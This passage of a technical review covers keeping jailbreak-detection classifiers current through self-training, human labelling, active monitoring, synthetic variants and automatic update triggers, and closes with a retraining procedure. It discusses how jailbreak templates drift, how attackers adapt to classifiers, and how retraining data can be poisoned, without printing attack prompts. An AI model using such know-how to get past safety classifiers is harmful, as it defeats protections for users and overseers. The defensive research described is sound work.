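At the stricter setting, retraining the classifier on its own labels cut misses from about 4% to 0.3%. Across ten random seeds, the miss rate varied by about two percentage points either way for the classifier trained once, and by less than 0.1 points for the retrained classifiers. Retraining therefore clearly helps, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. A false positive rate of 0.1% is also only about 20 of the harmless requests, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change the threshold.

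The data are almost three years old and cover only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. Piet and colleagues also assume attackers either do not know about the classifier or do not adapt their wording to it. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects changes in which templates were popular, and attackers trying to get past this classifier could have raised that figure further.

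### Source and label in JailbreaksOverTime

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a site where users posted templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and used them to simulate how people would choose among 76 templates. For each day, they drew ten templates, half the time in proportion to total votes and half in proportion to how fast the votes were growing. Another 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The harmless requests all come from WildChat, where the researchers also found 54 jailbreaks.

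A rule that labeled everything from WildChat harmless and everything else a jailbreak would be wrong only on those 54, an accuracy of 99.8%. The same kind of rule was about 90% accurate on Fomin's collection.

The researchers took several steps that limit other shortcuts. They added a different harmful request to each template that lacked one, so that the classifier could not memorise the requests, and they gave the JailbreakHub templates the same layout as the others. They also read about 1,200 WildChat requests that had drawn an apparently harmful answer, and left those without a jailbreak in the harmless class. That class therefore probably includes some openly harmful requests, which should stop the classifier from treating every harmful request as a jailbreak.

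Retraining does not remove the correlation between a prompt's source and its label. Piet and colleagues discarded JailbreakHub's own harmless prompts because they were mostly role-play and world-building, unlike ordinary use. This made the harmless class more realistic, but it also removed hard negatives, which are harmless prompts from the sharing sites that resemble jailbreaks.

The resulting test seems easy. At a 1% false positive rate, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 86.9% of these jailbreaks but only 21.2% of the attacks in Meta's private test set. Some of the public templates may have been in Prompt Guard's training data, which would also help explain the difference.

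The source problem affects the absolute error rates more than their rise over time, because the same sites supplied jailbreaks throughout. However, the rise may depend on very few templates. The 3,000 JailbreakChat examples contain about 40 copies of each template on average, and 5.5% of a typical month's jailbreaks is about 21 requests, so one popular template could account for all of them.

The dates are also approximate, because Piet and colleagues dated each template from the day its vote total peaked, which may be well after people started using it. The 54 WildChat jailbreaks are closest to live traffic, but even a classifier that caught all of them could miss up to 5.4% of similar jailbreaks, at 95% confidence.

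### How self-training follows gradual change

In self-training, a classifier labels its own new training data:

1. Train a classifier on examples labelled by people.
2. Run it on the next week's requests and save its verdicts as labels.
3. Add those requests to the training data and train a new classifier.
4. Use the new classifier to label the following week, and repeat.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) writes one round as

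h′ = argmin over f of Σ ℓ(f(x), h(x))

Here h is the old classifier, h′ is the new one, and the loss ℓ penalises a candidate f for disagreeing with h. The formula does not include the true label, so if h is wrong about a request, training pushes the new classifier to repeat the mistake.

A small example shows when this matters. Suppose some feature of the wording runs from 0 to 10, and harmless requests are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Jailbreaks start between 8 and 10 and move one point closer to the harmless requests each week. The classifier flags everything at or above a threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes, which is 5 at the start. After each week, it recalculates the averages from its own labels:

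| Week | Jailbreaks lie between | Threshold that week | Caught | Caught if the threshold stays at 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 and 9 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 and 8 | 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 5 and 7 | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 and 6 | 3.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | 3.0 | 100% | 0% |

Self-training succeeds because the classifier labels each week's requests correctly before the jailbreaks move again. If the jailbreaks had moved to between 3 and 5 in a single week, they would all have fallen below the threshold of 5. With 900 harmless requests and 100 jailbreaks, the classifier would have labeled all 1,000 as harmless, raising the harmless average from 1 to 1.3. With no new harmful examples, the harmful average would have stayed at 9, and the threshold would have risen to 5.15. Retraining would have made the classifier slightly worse, and it would have made the same mistake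 the following week.

A few human labels could correct this. Suppose reviewers find five of the 100 jailbreaks, with an average of 4, and the developer uses only these as the new harmful examples. Even with the other 95 still labelled harmless, the threshold falls to about 2.6, which is low enough to catch all 100 jailbreaks.

Experiments on images show the same difference between gradual and abrupt change. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), a classifier was 75% accurate on portraits from a later period than its training data. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy to 77%, while self-training on the intermediate periods first, in order, raised it to 84%.

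### When self-training stops working

Piet and colleagues tested self-training under less favourable conditions as well. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate:

| Set-up | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One month of initial labels, retrained weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
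| One week of initial labels, retrained monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month, using only the most uncertain half of new data | 2.0% | 2.2% | – |
| One month, with a model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month, training only a final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Self-training helped little or made results worse in every row except the first. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between the first two columns mean little. The comparison also depends on the threshold. With one week of initial labels, weekly self-training was worse than no retraining at a 1% false positive rate, but at 0.3% it cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%. Retraining on human labels worked well wherever the researchers tried it.

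In self-training, the classifier itself labels the examples it is most likely to get wrong. Active learning also selects uncertain examples, but people label them.

Self-training would also be riskier on live traffic because jailbreaks are rarer there. In this dataset, where they make up about a sixth of the examples, a classifier with a recall of 95.8% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong about only 0.5% or so of the examples it labelled as jailbreaks. If jailbreaks were 0.5% of requests, 17% of the examples labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and if they were 0.1%, about half would be. The next classifier would be trained to treat those harmless examples as jailbreaks.

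### Finding jailbreaks by their effects

Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring alongside self-training. Active monitoring detects jailbreaks by what a request does instead of how it is worded. It starts with requests that drew a harmful answer and uses a language model to separate the reusable wording from the specific request. It then tries that wording with ten other harmful requests on a small test model and reports a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm.

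At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 18.5% of all attempts. The self-trained classifier missed 0.2% of all attempts at the same rate. But on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak absent from the dataset, the classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones, while the monitor caught 51% and 79%.

The monitor can detect a jailbreak only after the main model has answered, and it wrongly flags some ordinary texts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it mainly to flag possible new attacks for analysts. When they applied it automatically to everything the classifier had passed, recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%.

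### Training on variants of a new jailbreak

Analysts who find a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model imitate each observed example with other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each of six jailbreak strategies. They compared five ways of using the results: fine-tuning a classifier, training a simpler classifier on embeddings, writing text-matching rules, showing similar examples to a classifier, and adding a protective instruction to the user's request.

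Fine-tuning worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions. Most of this reduction depended on the generated variants. Averaged over both kinds of test, the attack success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on copies of the observed examples and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. Using a more capable model to generate the variants also helped, but less consistently.

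The tests probably overstate how well this would work in practice. All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, where Golchin and Wetter found that most requests have a near-duplicate. Peng and colleagues trained and tested on different requests, but many test requests may have been nearly the same as training ones. The harmful training examples were jailbreaks and their machine-written variants, while the harmless ones came from WildChat, so an example's source again predicted its label. The researchers also used WildChat to measure refusals of harmless requests, and they acknowledge that the increase in refusals may be small partly because of training on that dataset.

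Anthropic has said that it can respond to new jailbreaks in a similar way, by generating synthetic jailbreaks that resemble them and training a new classifier on the synthetic ones. To find new jailbreaks, it pays rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires outside companies to monitor public forums and black markets.

### Choosing what starts a new round

Some systems decide automatically when to update. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for newly published jailbreak research at a set interval, such as every week or month, and updates its knowledge bases without human review. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, instead update a small classifier whenever a request looks unfamiliar. They represent each request as a list of numbers, z, and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the average μ of each class:

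d(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

The matrix S describes how the numbers vary in the training data, so the distance is large when a request differs in ways that training examples rarely do. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the classifier trains on the request.

On ten kinds of jailbreak, this method found 95.5% of the unfamiliar requests, and the classifier usually needed only two updates to reach its best recall on a new kind. However, every unfamiliar request in the test was a jailbreak. The classifier had trained on requests of fewer than 100 characters, so a long contract in live traffic might look just as unfamiliar. An automatic update could then train the classifier to label contracts as harmful.

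Harmful requests can also look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats to a classifier sold by Sangfor, a security company that employs some of the researchers. Requests involving two kinds of misinformation never looked unusual enough to start an update, so the classifier didn't adapt to them.

The company's own system requires a person to confirm each new threat before training starts. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the developers train a new classifier from the original base model on the data from all rounds. The system deploys the classifier only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the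 manual process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months, and failed on an attack in a language for which the language models wrote poor examples. These are the company's own figures, and the published test results cover six threats that the researchers selected.

One of the six shows that new wording can cause false alarms as well as misses. Before retraining, the classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless examples in the new training data were probably essential, since adding only harmful role-play would have strengthened the classifier's tendency to treat role-play itself as a sign of harm.

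Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that retraining pipelines can also take in deliberately corrupted examples. Tests against attackers who adapt to a defence generally find more failures than fixed test sets do, so a good result on last month's jailbreaks is not enough to show that a new version is safe to deploy.

### A retraining procedure

A developer can reduce these risks by separating the data used for training from the data used to judge it, and by keeping every change reversible:

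1. **Keep a fixed audit sample.** Before the first round, set aside a random sample of live traffic and examples of each known kind of jailbreak. Have people label them, and never train on them or their near-duplicates. When a new kind appears, set aside some of its examples as well.
2. **Get fresh human labels in every round.** Sample recent requests at random and by score, including requests that the classifier passed, and store the sampling weights. The fixed sample can show that the classifier has forgotten something, but only recent requests can show that it is missing something new.
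3. **Quarantine new data.** Hold user reports, machine-labelled requests and generated variants outside the training set. Check their origins, remove duplicates, limit how many come from one account or template, and have people review a random part of each batch before accepting it.
4. **Train from the same base model.** Use all accepted data, old and new, and set the threshold on recent harmless requests that are not in the training set.
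5. **Compare the new version with earlier ones.** Report recall for each kind of jailbreak and the false positive rate for ordinary requests. Compare with the best earlier result as well as the last one, because six rounds that each lose five points could lower a score by 30.
6. **Save a record of each version.** Include the model, threshold, policy, training examples and test results. Government guidance published by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures to protect training data.
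7. **Prepare to roll back.** Keep the previous version ready to run, and decide in advance which rise in misses or false alarms will bring it back.

A fixed sample may be too small to compare very low false positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, 2,000 harmless requests produce about two false alarms. A version with twice that rate produces about four, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The developer can instead test the new version in a shadow deployment and have reviewers read the requests that the old and new versions classify differently. If the versions disagree on 150 of 100,000 requests, labeling those 150 is enough to calculate the difference in their error counts, because both versions make the same errors on the rest.

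Rolling back also restores the weakness the new version was meant to fix. If the version records show which batch caused the problem, the developer can remove that batch and retrain on the rest. In the meantime, reviewers can manually check requests that resemble the new jailbreak.
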